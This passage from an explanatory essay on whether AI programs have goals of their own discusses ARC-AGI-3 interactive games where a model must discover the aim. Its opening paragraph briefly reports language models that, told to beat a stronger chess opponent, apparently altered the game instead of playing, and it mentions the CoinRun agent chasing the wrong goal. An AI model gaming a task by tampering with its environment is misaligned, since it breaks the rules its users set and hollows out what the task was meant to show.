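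The result does not show that these models cared about chess, or that they would have resisted an instruction to stop. They may also have misread the task, since someone told to beat a far stronger opponent, and able to alter the game, might take it for a test of ingenuity. Either way, the instruction specified the aim less precisely than its author probably supposed. A chess program has the rules and a list of legal moves built in, whereas a language model has to work out from a few words which means the user would accept.

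### Games whose aim the player has to discover

In all these games, somebody told the program what counted as winning, rewarded it for winning, or gave it records of play by people who knew. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the player gets none of this help and no instructions. It has to try actions, see what changes, and work out both how the game works and what the goal is. Its score depends partly on how efficiently it does this compared with people, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy.

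At the launch, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Newer models have since done far better.

None of the stone-game programs could do anything like this, because people have to supply them with new rules, records or rewards. A model that succeeds at ARC-AGI-3 has to decide for itself which outcome should count as a win, as B's programmer did for B. It may decide wrongly at first and competently pursue something worthless, as the CoinRun agent did, but it can correct the mistake during the same game. An observer who assumes a fixed goal will predict the model's early moves badly. It is more accurate to say that the model wants to complete the game but does not yet know what that involves.

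The wider aim still came from people, who had trained the model to complete tasks and set it this one. The designers of each game had also decided what would count as success. Someone who thinks that programs have only derived goals can therefore say that the model's goals were derived too. But the model formed its particular goal, such as bringing two shapes together, from what it saw. That goal was not in the program when the game began, and the model did not copy it from records of that game. It is hard to describe how the model formed the goal and acted on it without saying that the program was trying to do something.
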